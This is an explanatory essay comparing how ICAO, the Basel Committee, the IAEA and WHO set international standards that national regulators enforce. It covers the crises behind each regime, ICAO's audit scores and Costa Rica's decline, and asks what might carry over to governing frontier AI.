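# International standards with national enforcement in aviation, banking, nuclear safety and health, and what would transfer to frontier AI

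## How international rules and national enforcement fit together

In civil aviation, banking, nuclear power and public health, international bodies write common standards, and national authorities apply them to the airlines, banks, power plants and borders in their own territory. The international bodies have almost no direct power over firms. National regulators, or in Europe sometimes EU ones, have the power to ground an airliner, close a bank or order a reactor to shut down.

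Since about 2023, people who work on AI policy have looked to these regimes as possible templates for governing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, a group that changes quickly. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert case studies with the company's own commentary, explains that a developer in one country can build a system that someone in a second country misuses, harming people in a third. Microsoft sells AI and would gain from uniform rules across its markets, but the point about borders holds regardless. In late 2026 the newsletter Regroup Playbook argued for an "ICAO for AI", after the UN's aviation agency, while granting that no analogy fits AI perfectly.

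A comparison of this kind is useful only if it is detailed enough to show which parts of the four regimes would still work for frontier AI models and which depend on something AI lacks, such as an airport where an inspector can examine an aircraft.

### The five-step chain

The four regimes share a sequence of steps, although the steps differ a great deal in strength from one regime to another.

1. An international body writes a standard.
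2. Each state adopts the standard in its own law.
3. A national regulator applies that law to firms, by licensing, inspecting and penalising them.
4. Someone outside checks the regulator.
5. A failure has consequences for the firm or the state, or it has none.

The fourth step, the least familiar, is an oversight audit. It checks the regulator's laws, staff and practice, while the regulator checks the firms. When regulators or experts from other states carry out the audit, it is also a peer review. Public health fits the third step a little awkwardly because many of the duties fall on the state itself, such as detecting and reporting outbreaks.

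An ordinary passenger flight from Vancouver to Tokyo on a Canadian-registered airliner involves all five steps. Its legal basis is the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), known as the Chicago Convention. The treaty also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO's member states elect a standing Council of states, which needs a two-thirds vote to adopt standards on matters such as pilot licences and airworthiness. A standard then takes effect unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval.

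Canada then writes the standard into its own aviation regulations. If it finds part of the standard impracticable or wants a different rule, it must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO tells every other member.

Transport Canada, the federal department that regulates aviation, then registers the aircraft, certifies it as airworthy and licenses the pilots. The aircraft carries these documents. Japan does not repeat the checks when the aircraft arrives, because Article 33 of the Convention obliges each state to accept the certificates of the country of registration if the requirements behind them meet or exceed the international minimum. This mutual recognition lets one aircraft serve dozens of countries with a single set of documents. Over the high seas of the North Pacific, where no state is sovereign, the flight follows the rules of the air set under the Convention. Canada is still responsible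 for making sure that its aircraft obey them.

The fourth step exists because of the proviso in Article 33. Japanese officials may search the aircraft after it lands and read its certificates, but they can tell little from a certificate about how carefully it was issued. Someone has to examine Transport Canada to find that out, so ICAO sends auditors to national authorities.

If the examination goes badly, Japan can restrict or withdraw the airline's market access, within the limits of its agreements with Canada, because no scheduled international flight may enter a country without that country's permission. Governments settle such permissions mostly in bilateral deals because, as Regroup Playbook recounts, the United States and Britain could not agree in 1944 on who should control routes and fares. Canada has committed to prosecuting people who break the rules.

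ICAO's own powers are weak by comparison. Its Council reports infractions to the member states. If an airline defies a final decision in a formal dispute, the members have promised to close their airspace to it. A state in default under the same procedure loses its vote in the organisation. ICAO cannot fine the airline or ground its aircraft, and it relies on each government to carry out the airspace ban.

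### The four bodies compared

Three of the four bodies have states as members. The exception is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose members are central banks and bank supervisors (the banking term for regulators). Central bank governors from the Group of Ten countries set it up in 1974. It has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page by the Polish financial regulator KNF. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards for nuclear plants and hosts the main safety treaties. The World Health Organization (WHO) administers the International Health Regulations (IHR), the rules on detecting, reporting and responding to outbreaks.

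| Body | Founded | Members | Legal force of its standards | Who enforces | Who checks the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | 1947, under a treaty of 1944 | 193 states | Binding on a state unless it gives notice of a difference | National aviation authorities | ICAO auditors, and some foreign authorities |
| Basel Committee | 1974 | 45 central banks and supervisors | None | National bank supervisors | Reviews by fellow members |
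| IAEA | 1957 | About 180 states | None for the safety standards; the separate Convention on Nuclear Safety binds its parties | National nuclear regulators | Peer review at treaty meetings, and missions by invitation |
| WHO | 1948 | 194 states on its own count | The IHR bind every party that does not opt out in time | National health and border authorities | Mostly the state's own reports; outside evaluation is voluntary |

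WHO's membership is in dispute. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026) gives 193 members, because the US government declared its withdrawal complete on 22 January 2026. Sassmannshausen reports in *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO* (2026) that WHO has not accepted the US exit as legally binding, because the US left its 2024 and 2025 dues unpaid. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly also declined to recognise Argentina's departure. WHO treats states that try to leave as inactive members that can return without reapplying.

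### Binding, opt-out and non-binding rules

A state can stand in three different legal relations to an international rule.

A binding treaty creates obligations for a state only once it has formally consented, usually by ratification, and the state then owes compliance to the other parties. One example is the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which the IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety* (2022) describes as the first binding treaty on the safety of nuclear installations. The convention's parties report on their power plants every three years and question one another's reports. Ratification makes consent firm, but it is slow. WHO's members approved a new Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 by 124 votes, with 11 abstentions, but each state must still ratify it to be bound. KFF noted in March 2026 that negotiators were still working on an annex about sharing pathogens and the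 resulting benefits.

An opt-out rule shifts the burden of acting to states that object, because it binds every state that does not do so before a deadline. WHO's members adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024, for example, and the Director-General's formal notice on 19 September started a ten-month clock. The British government reviewed the amendments during that time and then accepted all of them, according to the UK Parliament's record of questions and statements. The United States announced its rejection on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. It was already withdrawing from WHO, but HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) acknowledged that silence would have bound it regardless. A few other countries also opted out. WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025) put the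 number of parties to the regulations at 196 on the day the amendments took effect, fifteen months after their adoption.

ICAO's standards work in a similar but milder way. A government that departs from an amended standard has sixty days to give notice, and it can depart on a single point while keeping the rest. Other states then know where its practice differs, and they can refuse an aircraft or pilot whose certificate or licence falls short of the international minimum. Opting out is therefore easy, but it may still restrict the country's airlines abroad.

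A non-binding standard creates no legal duty between states. Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, its decisions "do not have legal force", but members commit to put its standards into domestic law by an agreed date and to undergo reviews of how closely they have done so. The IAEA asks for less. According to the IAEA, states may adopt its safety standards in their own regulations at their discretion. Britain's nuclear regulator, for instance, used them as a benchmark when it revised its own safety principles, according to ONR's *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*.

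These categories describe what a state owes other states, not what a firm owes its regulator. A bank in Warsaw must obey Polish and EU law on capital, even though the Basel text behind that law was voluntary. A standard can also become more binding when another body adopts it. The IAEA first published rules for transporting radioactive material in 1961, and it notes that they now form the basis of ICAO's rules. If the flight to Tokyo carries medical isotopes, their packaging follows a text that began as nuclear guidance. A standard's legal form is therefore a poor guide to how far it reaches. Whether legal form predicts compliance is a harder question, and the answer depends on the incentives in each industry.

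### Why states keep enforcement at home

The most obvious reason for leaving enforcement to states is that it requires police power. Enforcers must be able to enter premises, seize records, impose fines and, if necessary, make arrests. States reserve those powers for themselves, and the Chicago Convention opens by recognising each state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace. An international inspectorate with comparable powers would need every member state to let foreign officials use force, or something close to it, on its territory.

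National regulators also know more about what they regulate. They work in the local language, understand the local courts and see the same plants and firms year after year. Under the Basel Committee's charter, a country that cannot copy a standard word for word into its legal system should aim for the greatest possible equivalence in the rule and its outcome. Judging what is equivalent requires a good knowledge of that legal system.

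Governments are also reluctant to let foreign inspectors see how guards protect a reactor or what is in a bank's loan book, and they wrote the common rules to leave out most of what they are keenest to hide. The Chicago Convention excludes military, customs and police aircraft, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only civil power plants on land.

Governments also want control over enforcement because they are accountable for failures. When a reactor leaks or a bank fails, voters and courts hold their own government responsible. The IAEA's *Safety regulations* page describes regulating safety as a national responsibility. The United States rejected the health amendments largely on this ground. Observador's *Estados Unidos rejeitam alterações adotadas pela OMS para combater pandemias* (2025) quotes the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio,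 on the danger to America's sovereign right to make its own health policy. In its announcement, the US also claimed that WHO would gain the power to order lockdowns. WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, denied this, and the text supports him, since the regulations define WHO's emergency recommendations as non-binding advice. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, called the rejection misguided. But the episode suggests that even a rule that leaves enforcement entirely to national governments can provoke objections about foreign control.

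### Why they still want common rules

If every state wrote its own rules, each would still be exposed to the failures of others, because passengers carry infections across borders and wind carries fallout. According to the IAEA, even countries without reactors therefore have an interest in nuclear safety elsewhere, above all in neighbouring states. A government has no authority over its neighbour's power plant, but a shared standard at least gives it grounds to ask about the plant's safety.

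Trade is a more everyday motive for common standards. Without an agreed minimum for airworthiness and pilot training, Japan would have to examine the Canadian aircraft and its crew itself, as would every other country the airline flies to. Common standards save governments that work and save firms the cost of satisfying many regulators separately, so industry often supports them.

States also fear that others will undercut them. A bank that funds itself with less capital and more debt can often lend at lower rates but is more likely to collapse. If one country permits this, banks elsewhere lose business and press their own supervisors to relax the rules. A common minimum lets a supervisor be strict without its banks losing business to those in laxer countries, as long as other countries apply it too. The Basel Committee therefore monitors how members apply its standards, with the stated aim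 of a "level playing field" among internationally active banks.

That last condition gives each government a reason to want close scrutiny of other countries' regulators. Each government has less reason to invite scrutiny of its own regulator, because that may expose embarrassing gaps or lead to its firms losing market access. For this reason, states have probably found it easier to agree on standards than on outside checks. The IAEA still sends regulatory review missions only when governments request them.

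## The crises that led to the four regimes

Disasters sped up international rule-making in banking, nuclear safety and health, often by reviving earlier work, but aviation's rules came about without one. This is a weaker claim than the usual explanation, that governments which stand to gain from common rules agree on them when a disaster forces them to. Amrein (2024), in *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, writes that changes in banking regulation are often the outcome of financial crises, and accounts of nuclear and health law often begin with Chernobyl and SARS.

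### Chicago, 1944

Governments called the Chicago conference as part of their planning for peace, not in response to an air crash. According to ICAO's history of the event, Canada, Britain and the United States began serious talks about post-war aviation in the spring of 1942. The war had stopped most European airlines from flying, but it had also shown that aircraft could carry large numbers of people and goods over long distances. Delegates from 52 states met on 1 November 1944. The Soviet Union had recalled its delegation on the way there because it objected to the presence of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, and it did not join the Chicago Convention until 1970.

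The delegates had earlier treaties to build on. The Paris Convention of 1919 had 33 member states and a permanent commission, and 11 states had ratified a separate convention signed in Havana in 1928. The Chicago conference hired the head of the Paris commission's secretariat, Albert Roper, as a consultant.

Most of the disagreement was about commerce. American airlines had kept operating during the war and some had prospered, so they stood to gain most from an open market. The US delegation, led by the diplomat Adolf Berle, asked for "freedom in the air", with airlines competing for traffic as they saw fit. Lord Swinton's British delegation wanted "order in the air", with an international authority to allocate routes and limit the number of flights. By 20 November the talks had stalled. Roosevelt and Churchill exchanged telegrams but could not settle the dispute.

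Meanwhile, a technical committee with ten subcommittees drafted twelve annexes in a few weeks, on subjects such as airworthiness, air traffic control and telecommunications. The annexes did not determine whose airlines would carry the Atlantic traffic, which probably helps explain why agreement came so quickly.

The conference then moved the commercial dispute out of the main treaty by offering states two optional agreements. One let airlines fly over other signatories' territory and land there to refuel, and the other also let them carry paying passengers between countries. The conference also wrote a standard form for bilateral deals, which governments later used widely. Delegates signed the Convention on 7 December, the conference's 37th day. An interim organisation began work in June 1945, and the Convention took effect on 4 April 1947, thirty days after the 26th ratification.

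Few people at the time thought the conference had gone well. Time magazine described "an atmosphere of frustration", and both Roosevelt and Churchill considered the Convention a failure because it left routes and market shares unsettled. ICAO now ranks the conference among the most successful ever held, though it is not a neutral judge, since the conference created it. But the technical work lasted, and the twelve draft annexes have grown into nineteen.

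The war was a crisis, and it gave governments an unusual chance to redesign the aviation industry. But the war doesn't fit the disaster theory, because the 1944 treaty was not a response to an event that had exposed a danger in flying.

### Herstatt, 1974

Bankhaus Herstatt of Cologne was only the 35th-biggest bank in West Germany, according to *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt Bank* (Norman, 2015). It had lost heavily on foreign exchange trading, and on 26 June 1974 the German supervisor withdrew its licence. The authorities closed the bank at 15:30, after the German banking day had ended but while it was still morning in New York.

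The time difference mattered because a currency trade consists of two separate payments, each normally made in the country that issues the currency. Suppose a London bank had agreed to sell Herstatt 25 million Deutsche marks for $10 million, with both payments due on 26 June.

1. In the morning, the London bank pays 25 million marks to Herstatt in Germany. It cannot reverse the payment.
2. At 15:30 German time, the authorities close Herstatt.
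3. In New York, Chase Manhattan, which makes Herstatt's dollar payments for it, stops sending them. The $10 million never arrives.

The London bank has lost its marks and has only an unsecured claim on the insolvent Herstatt. If the liquidator eventually pays 60 cents in the dollar, the loss is $4 million. If Herstatt had closed a day earlier, the London bank could have sold its marks to someone else. Even at a worse rate of 2.55 marks to the dollar, it would have received about $9.8 million and lost only $200,000. The few hours between the two payments make the loss about twenty times larger.

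Those amounts are invented. *Settlement risk in foreign exchange markets and CLS Bank* (Galati, 2002) puts the value of Herstatt's actual unsettled trades at about $200 million. The wider damage came when other banks refused to pay anyone until they had received what they were owed. Over the next three days, the gross amount passing through New York's main system for such payments fell by an estimated 60%.

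Norman, who works at the Bank of England, found in its archives that the trouble lasted for weeks. From 1 July, New York's clearing banks allowed one another to recall a payment until the following morning. They recalled only two or three a day at first, all from small banks, but a foreign bank could no longer treat a dollar payment as final on the day it arrived. By mid-July Schroders, a London merchant bank, needed half a day to raise six-month deposits, which had previously taken five minutes.

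Other banks were also in trouble the year Herstatt failed. Franklin National Bank had collapsed in the United States in May, and Britain was in the middle of a crisis among its smaller lenders. In September the Group of Ten governors, who already met regularly in Basel, decided to set up a standing committee of supervisors. The Bank for International Settlements hosts the committee, and its *History of the Basel Committee* dates the first meeting to February 1975. Later that year the committee issued a paper known as the Concordat, which aimed to leave no bank unsupervised by dividing responsibility for a bank's foreign branches and subsidiaries between supervisors in its home country and those in the host country.

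The connection between Herstatt and the committee's later work is looser. *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution* (Drach, 2018) describes how the committee began as a club for exchanging ideas and only gradually became a standard-setter. Its first capital accord came in July 1988, fourteen years after Herstatt. The accord required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, a total in which each asset's value is multiplied by a percentage that reflects its risk.

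Amrein traces the accord to other pressures. The Latin American debt crisis of 1982 raised doubts about whether large banks could absorb their losses. The US Congress wanted stricter capital rules but feared that they would put American banks at a disadvantage, particularly against Japanese banks, which operated with much less capital. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a deal that bypassed the committee, which then hurried to reach its own agreement by December.

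The danger that Herstatt had exposed took even longer to address. Supervisors began meeting within eight months of Herstatt's closure, but banks went on trading for decades with a version of the risk that had caused the panic. In September 2002 a group of large banks opened CLS Bank, which settles both halves of a currency trade at the same time, so neither side can pay without being paid. Schenk (2024), in *Moving Money*, counts almost thirty years between the failure and this institutional response.

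### Chernobyl, 1986

Reactor number 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell its neighbours. Energia.gr's *How Sweden alerted the world about the danger of the Chernobyl disaster* reports that early on 28 April, a worker with contaminated shoes set off a radiation monitor at the Forsmark nuclear plant, north of Stockholm. His colleagues first feared an accident at their own plant, then worked out that the radiation came from about 1,100 kilometres away. Their discovery helped to force the Soviet authorities to disclose what had happened.

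Before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states cooperated on nuclear matters through the IAEA and a similar agency of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2006), a background paper from KSU, the Swedish nuclear industry's training company, describes this as general technical cooperation and explains that the accident convinced politicians they needed stronger agreements. At a special session on 24–26 September 1986, IAEA members adopted two conventions, one on notifying other states of an accident and one on helping a state that has suffered one.

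The notification convention was a direct response to the Soviet silence about Chernobyl. According to the IAEA, a state must report the time, place and nature of any accident that may send a significant release of radioactive material across a border, either directly to the affected states or through the agency. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) entered into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion, partly because it needed the consent of only three states. It now has 136 parties, including a few international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* page.

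A treaty on how to run nuclear plants safely took much longer. Several countries, including Sweden, proposed one in response to Chernobyl, according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* page. States adopted it in 1994, and it took effect in 1996. A plausible reason for the delay is that the safety convention commits governments to regular questioning by other states, whereas a promise to report accidents requires little of a government until it has one.

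### SARS, 2002–03

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new coronavirus disease, appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in late 2002. WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003), written in the middle of the outbreak, gives a chronology. Doctors later traced cases back to 16 November. China's health ministry told WHO about the outbreak 87 days after that date, on 11 February 2003, when it had counted 305 cases and five deaths. Three days later, WHO heard that the outbreak was coming under control.

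That month a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong travelled to Hong Kong while ill and infected people at his hotel, who started hospital outbreaks in Hong Kong, Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March and emergency travel advice on 15 March. China did not begin daily reporting by province until April. By the end of the first week of May, 30 countries had reported more than 7,000 probable cases and more than 500 deaths, and Beijing was finding around 100 new cases a day.

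WHO used the outbreak to argue for prompt reporting. The places that had cases before its travel advice suffered the largest outbreaks, while health authorities in almost all the places reached later stopped the disease or kept case numbers very low. This suggests that early warning helped, but the places reached later may also have received fewer infected travellers. Vietnam is stronger evidence. It was among the first places hit, and severely, but it reported openly, asked WHO for help quickly and became the first country to stop local transmission.

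China's delay did not breach the International Health Regulations' reporting duty, which then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and not a new respiratory disease, however dangerous. Fidler (2005) points out in *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security* that delegates had discussed those three diseases at the first international sanitary conference in 1851.

In May 1995 the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members sit, ordered a revision of the outdated International Health Regulations. WHO circulated a draft in 1998, but the revision became a priority only after SARS, according to *International Health Regulations* by the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists. *Revision of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations*, a paper from the American Society of International Law, reports that in May 2003, during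 the outbreak, the Assembly told WHO's staff to have a final text ready for its 2005 meeting. The Assembly adopted the new regulations on 23 May 2005, and they took effect in 2007.

Of the four histories, the revision of the International Health Regulations gives the best evidence that a disaster can speed up rule-making, because the same project can be compared before and after SARS. The revision moved slowly for eight years and then took two years to finish. SARS does not explain all of the change in pace, since the drafters could draw on those eight years of work, and CIDRAP News' *WHO updates rules to prevent spread of disease* (2005) reported that WHO also cited outbreaks of avian influenza in the two years before adoption. A similar burst of reform followed COVID-19. In June 2024, members adopted amendments that Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth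 Edition)*, call the most significant since the post-SARS text.

### Whether a disaster is necessary

The time from crisis to rule ranged from a few months to well over a decade. Aviation had no triggering disaster, so its time in the table starts from the opening of the Chicago conference.

| Subject | Starting point | First agreed text | Binding rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Conference opens, November 1944 | December 1944 (5 weeks) | April 1947 (2 years 5 months) |
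| Bank supervision | Herstatt closes, June 1974 | Concordat, 1975 (within 18 months) | None between states |
| Bank capital | Herstatt closes, June 1974 | July 1988 (14 years) | None between states |
| Reporting nuclear accidents | Chernobyl explodes, April 1986 | September 1986 (5 months) | October 1986 (6 months) |
| Safety of nuclear plants | Chernobyl explodes, April 1986 | 1994 (about 8 years) | 1996 (about 10 years) |
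| Disease outbreaks | First known SARS cases, November 2002 | May 2005 (2½ years) | 2007 (more than 4 years) |

These intervals depend heavily on the starting date. If we count from 1995, when WHO's members ordered the revision, the health regulations took ten years to adopt and about twelve to enter into force. The bank capital accord took six years rather than fourteen if its real trigger was the debt crisis of 1982.

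The Chicago Convention shows that states can write international standards without a disaster prompting them. States also founded the IAEA in 1957, almost three decades before Chernobyl. Banking supervisors from the European Economic Community began meeting in 1969 to discuss harmonising their laws, five years before Herstatt failed. Mourlon-Druol's *Banking Union in Historical Perspective* examined the European Commission's plans from this period and concluded that the initial project "was not crisis-driven".

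The European Commission's first draft of a banking directive, in 1972, would have regulated all credit institutions, including their solvency and liquidity. Amrein recounts that the Commission scaled back the plan once Britain, which preferred informal supervision, joined the Community. The directive that members adopted in 1977 required banks to obtain a licence and hold adequate funds, but it set no minimum capital ratio. Herstatt had collapsed during the negotiations, but the shock was evidently not enough to restore the original plan.

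Disasters do not reliably produce rules. Cholera spread across Europe from 1830, but governments did not hold their first sanitary conference until 1851 or adopt a convention until 1892. AIDS exposed the weakness of the International Health Regulations in the 1980s, according to the People's Health Movement, yet the World Health Assembly did not order a revision until 1995. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 did not lead to a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents, although the need for one was much the same as it was after Chernobyl in 1986.

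Commerce was partly responsible for regimes that people attribute to disasters. According to Fidler, quarantine had become a patchwork of national rules that delayed ships and cost merchants money, and the early sanitary conventions limited the precautions that a state could impose on trade. American fears about Japanese competition were a major reason for the 1988 capital accord. The prospect of a large new industry brought 52 states together at Chicago in wartime. In each case, a government could expect some economic benefit from common rules whether or not another disaster occurred.

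The choice of cases is also a problem. Comparisons include these four regimes because they exist and are well known, so looking back from them will turn up crises that seem to have led to rules. A fair test would list disasters and attempts at international agreement, including the failures, and count how many of each ended in a rule. Without such a count, Chernobyl and SARS offer little basis for predicting whether the AI incidents of 2026 will lead to a treaty.

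Having an organisation already in place may matter as much as the disaster itself. In 1986 the IAEA could call its members to a special session within five months of the Chernobyl accident. The central bank governors already met regularly in Basel when Herstatt failed, and WHO's staff had been revising its health regulations for eight years when SARS emerged. Europe had nothing comparable when cholera arrived in 1830. Governments did not create a permanent international health office until 1902, when they set up a regional one for the Americas. A wider one followed in 1907.

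## Aviation standards and ICAO's audits of national authorities

ICAO manages more than 12,000 Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs) across the 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention and six sets of more detailed procedures. A standard binds any state that does not notify ICAO that its own practice differs, while ICAO considers recommended practices desirable but not binding.

National authorities have to turn these rules into working oversight of airlines, and some do it much better than others.

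### From a proposal to a licensed airline

ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* page lists accident reports among the sources of new work. Suppose investigators of a cargo fire recommend a new kind of smoke detector for airliners. If ICAO's staff, its Air Navigation Commission and its Council agree to take up the recommendation, a panel of specialists from governments and industry drafts a text.

The Air Navigation Commission then reviews the draft. States nominate the commissioners and the Council appoints them, but according to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission* page they act independently of any state. The Commission sends the draft to governments and industry for comment and revises it. *The making of a new ICAO Standard*, on ICAO's news site Uniting Aviation, says the final version goes to the Council with an impact assessment and an implementation plan. Manufacturers and airlines can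 therefore influence the rules at several points. This brings in expertise that governments lack, but it also gives firms a chance to weaken the rules they will have to follow.

The Council then votes on the standard, which needs a two-thirds majority to pass. That is now 27 votes, because the Council grew from 36 seats to 40 in June 2026. allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* reports that Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia won the new seats in November. The enlargement shows why ICAO keeps technical rules out of the Convention. ICAO's members approved the amendment enlarging the Council in 2016, but it took effect only when Ecuador became the 128th state to ratify it, according to CAPA's *ICAO Council to expand from 36 to 40 member states* (2026). A standard needs no ratification and typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption.

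In ICAO's chart of the process, a standard applies about eight months after the Council adopts it. If the Council adopted the smoke detector rule on 1 March, states would receive the text by mid-March and could register disapproval until the start of June. The rule would become effective around 1 July unless a majority of the members (97 of the 193) objected. States would have to apply it from about 1 November.

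Article 38 of the Convention requires states to notify ICAO of differences. The treaty allows sixty days, but the chart uses a later working deadline of one month before the standard applies, or about 1 October in this example.

This depends on governments noticing where they differ from ICAO's standards. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* for 2022 to 2024 found that only a little over 60% of audited states had an effective system for identifying and reporting differences. About a third of members lacked thorough procedures for updating their aviation law in time when an annex changes. A government that reports no differences may be complying, or it may not have compared its rules with ICAO's.

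In a country that does keep up, the authority adds the smoke detector to its regulations. Before the authority issues an airline the air operator certificate it needs to carry passengers, inspectors examine its aircraft, manuals, maintenance and training. They must then keep inspecting the airline for as long as it flies, but ICAO found that 45% of states had not finished setting up a full inspection programme for certified airlines. About 40% had no working procedures for escalating penalties, such as fines and suspensions, against airlines that leave known problems unfixed.

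### Recognition under Article 33

Weak inspection in one country matters to others because Article 33 lets a Canadian airliner land in Tokyo on Canadian certificates and licences, as long as Canada's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards.

That condition covers a country's requirements, not how well its authority applies them. Article 33 does not spell out what other states may do when a country has excellent requirements but nobody qualified to apply them. The Convention is clearer about acknowledged shortfalls. Articles 39 and 40 require the authority to write the shortfall on the certificate or licence, and the aircraft or pilot then needs each country's permission to enter.

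Leasing complicates oversight because an airline may fly aircraft registered in another country, far from that country's inspectors. Article 83 bis, a later addition to the Convention, allows the country of registration to transfer its duties to the airline's home country. According to ICAO, most states that have ratified the article have gaps in the laws they need to use it, which can leave it unclear who is responsible for an aircraft's safety.

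### The audit programme

ICAO began its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1999, after accidents rose during the late 1980s and 1990s. By the end of 2024 it had audited 187 of its 193 member states. Since 2013 it has also monitored states between visits, partly through documents they submit online.

The auditors look for eight "critical elements" of a national oversight system. ICAO gives world averages for each, using results from 159 states.

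| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Operating regulations | Detailed national rules that conform to the annexes | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. State system and functions | An authority with defined duties, enough staff and enough money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
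| 4. Qualified technical personnel | Minimum qualifications and training for inspectors | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks before a person or firm may operate | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspection of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Prompt correction of known problems, with penalties if necessary | 55.1% | 57.1% |

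Scores for laws, staffing and guidance (elements 1 to 5) rose by an average of 9.6 points over the decade. Scores for licensing, inspection and correction (elements 6 to 8) rose by an average of 3.7 points, and the score for correction rose by only two. Governments evidently find it easier to pass aviation laws than to make airlines fix their faults, particularly when the government owns the airline.

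Auditors test the elements with protocol questions, and mark each answer satisfactory or not satisfactory. The edition in use from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions, covering eight areas such as personnel licensing, airworthiness and air navigation services. The state has to produce evidence. If it cannot, the auditors issue a finding, which stays open until ICAO has verified a correction. ICAO then calculates the effective implementation score:

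**Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100**

A country that does not build aircraft can skip the questions on aircraft design and manufacturing. If 750 questions apply to it and 600 of its answers are satisfactory, it scores 80%. Each question has the same weight, so a gap in a filing procedure lowers the score as much as a failure to supervise the people who test pilots. ICAO partly compensates by calculating a separate score for priority questions, which have a significant effect on operational safety.

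ICAO flags some urgent failures separately rather than relying on average scores. It raises a significant safety concern when a state lets an airline or other licence holder operate without meeting minimum requirements, which puts international flights at immediate risk. According to ICAO's *USOAP Results* page, the concern is about the state's oversight and doesn't necessarily mean that a particular airline or airport is unsafe. ICAO shares the details with all its members, and each decides whether to act.

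### Costa Rica's fall

Costa Rica scored 89.7% in 2017. After ICAO's auditors returned in October and November 2025, its score dropped to 61.9%, according to the Costa Rican newspaper La Nación, which cites ICAO's interactive results viewer for the new figure. That is about seven points below the 2025 world average of 69% reported in Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*.

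If 800 questions had applied on both occasions, the number of satisfactory answers would have fallen from about 718 to 495. The score for personnel licensing fell from 91.3% to 39.2%, and that for the organisation of the authority from 100% to 54.5%. ICAO had introduced a new edition of the questions for audits after 1 July 2025. The new questions may account for part of the fall, but they seem unlikely to account for most of a drop that large.

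The government gave no explanation. In November 2025 the transport minister and the aviation authority rejected the preliminary results because they were not final. When the final score appeared, the minister's office told La Nación that he had not been aware of it.

ICAO cannot punish Costa Rica for a low score. The bigger risk for the country's airlines is that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will make its own assessment and stop them from adding US routes. The FAA had already downgraded Costa Rica in 2019, when its published ICAO score was still 89.7%. Either oversight had deteriorated within two years or the ICAO audit had missed something the FAA considered serious.

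Outdated audit scores are a widespread problem. *USOAP Insight* (ICAO, 2026) lists 20 audits and related activities in 2025, along with seven postponements. At that pace, ICAO would need almost ten years to reach every member once. It issued 2,862 findings that year and closed only 985. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took over the programme in 2026, sees a clear need to explore time limits for old results, but ICAO has not decided on any.

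Scores can rise just as sharply. Oriental News' *Nigeria records improved aviation safety performance* reports that Nigeria's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to a preliminary 91.45% in April 2026. The later score came from a validation mission, in which ICAO checks whether a state has corrected earlier findings. Such a mission is much more likely to raise a score than a fresh audit, which can turn up new problems. Among states with repeat audits over the past decade, ICAO counted 50 cases in which the score rose, by 20.8 points on average, and 39 in which it fell, by an average of 15.3. ICAO takes the net gain as a sign that the audits help. But scores fell in more than two-fifths of the cases, so a good score is weak evidence about an authority several years later.

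It is harder to tell whether the audits have made flying safer. ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents since 1999 with a projection from earlier accident rates, and the actual number is far lower. But ICAO acknowledges that aircraft and training also improved over those years, and the comparison can't separate their effects from those of the audits. Single-year figures vary too much to help. Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people.

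### Accident investigation under Annex 13

Annex 13 governs the investigation of accidents and serious incidents. Its sole stated objective is to prevent further ones. It rules out apportioning blame or liability because a mechanic who expects investigators to pass her account to a prosecutor has good reason to leave out her own mistake, which someone else may then repeat. Courts can still decide who was at fault in separate proceedings.

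The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built can each send a representative, as can the airline's home country. The lead country should send a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, publish a final one within a year. Its safety recommendations are not binding, but a country that receives one has to reply with what it has done or why it has done nothing.

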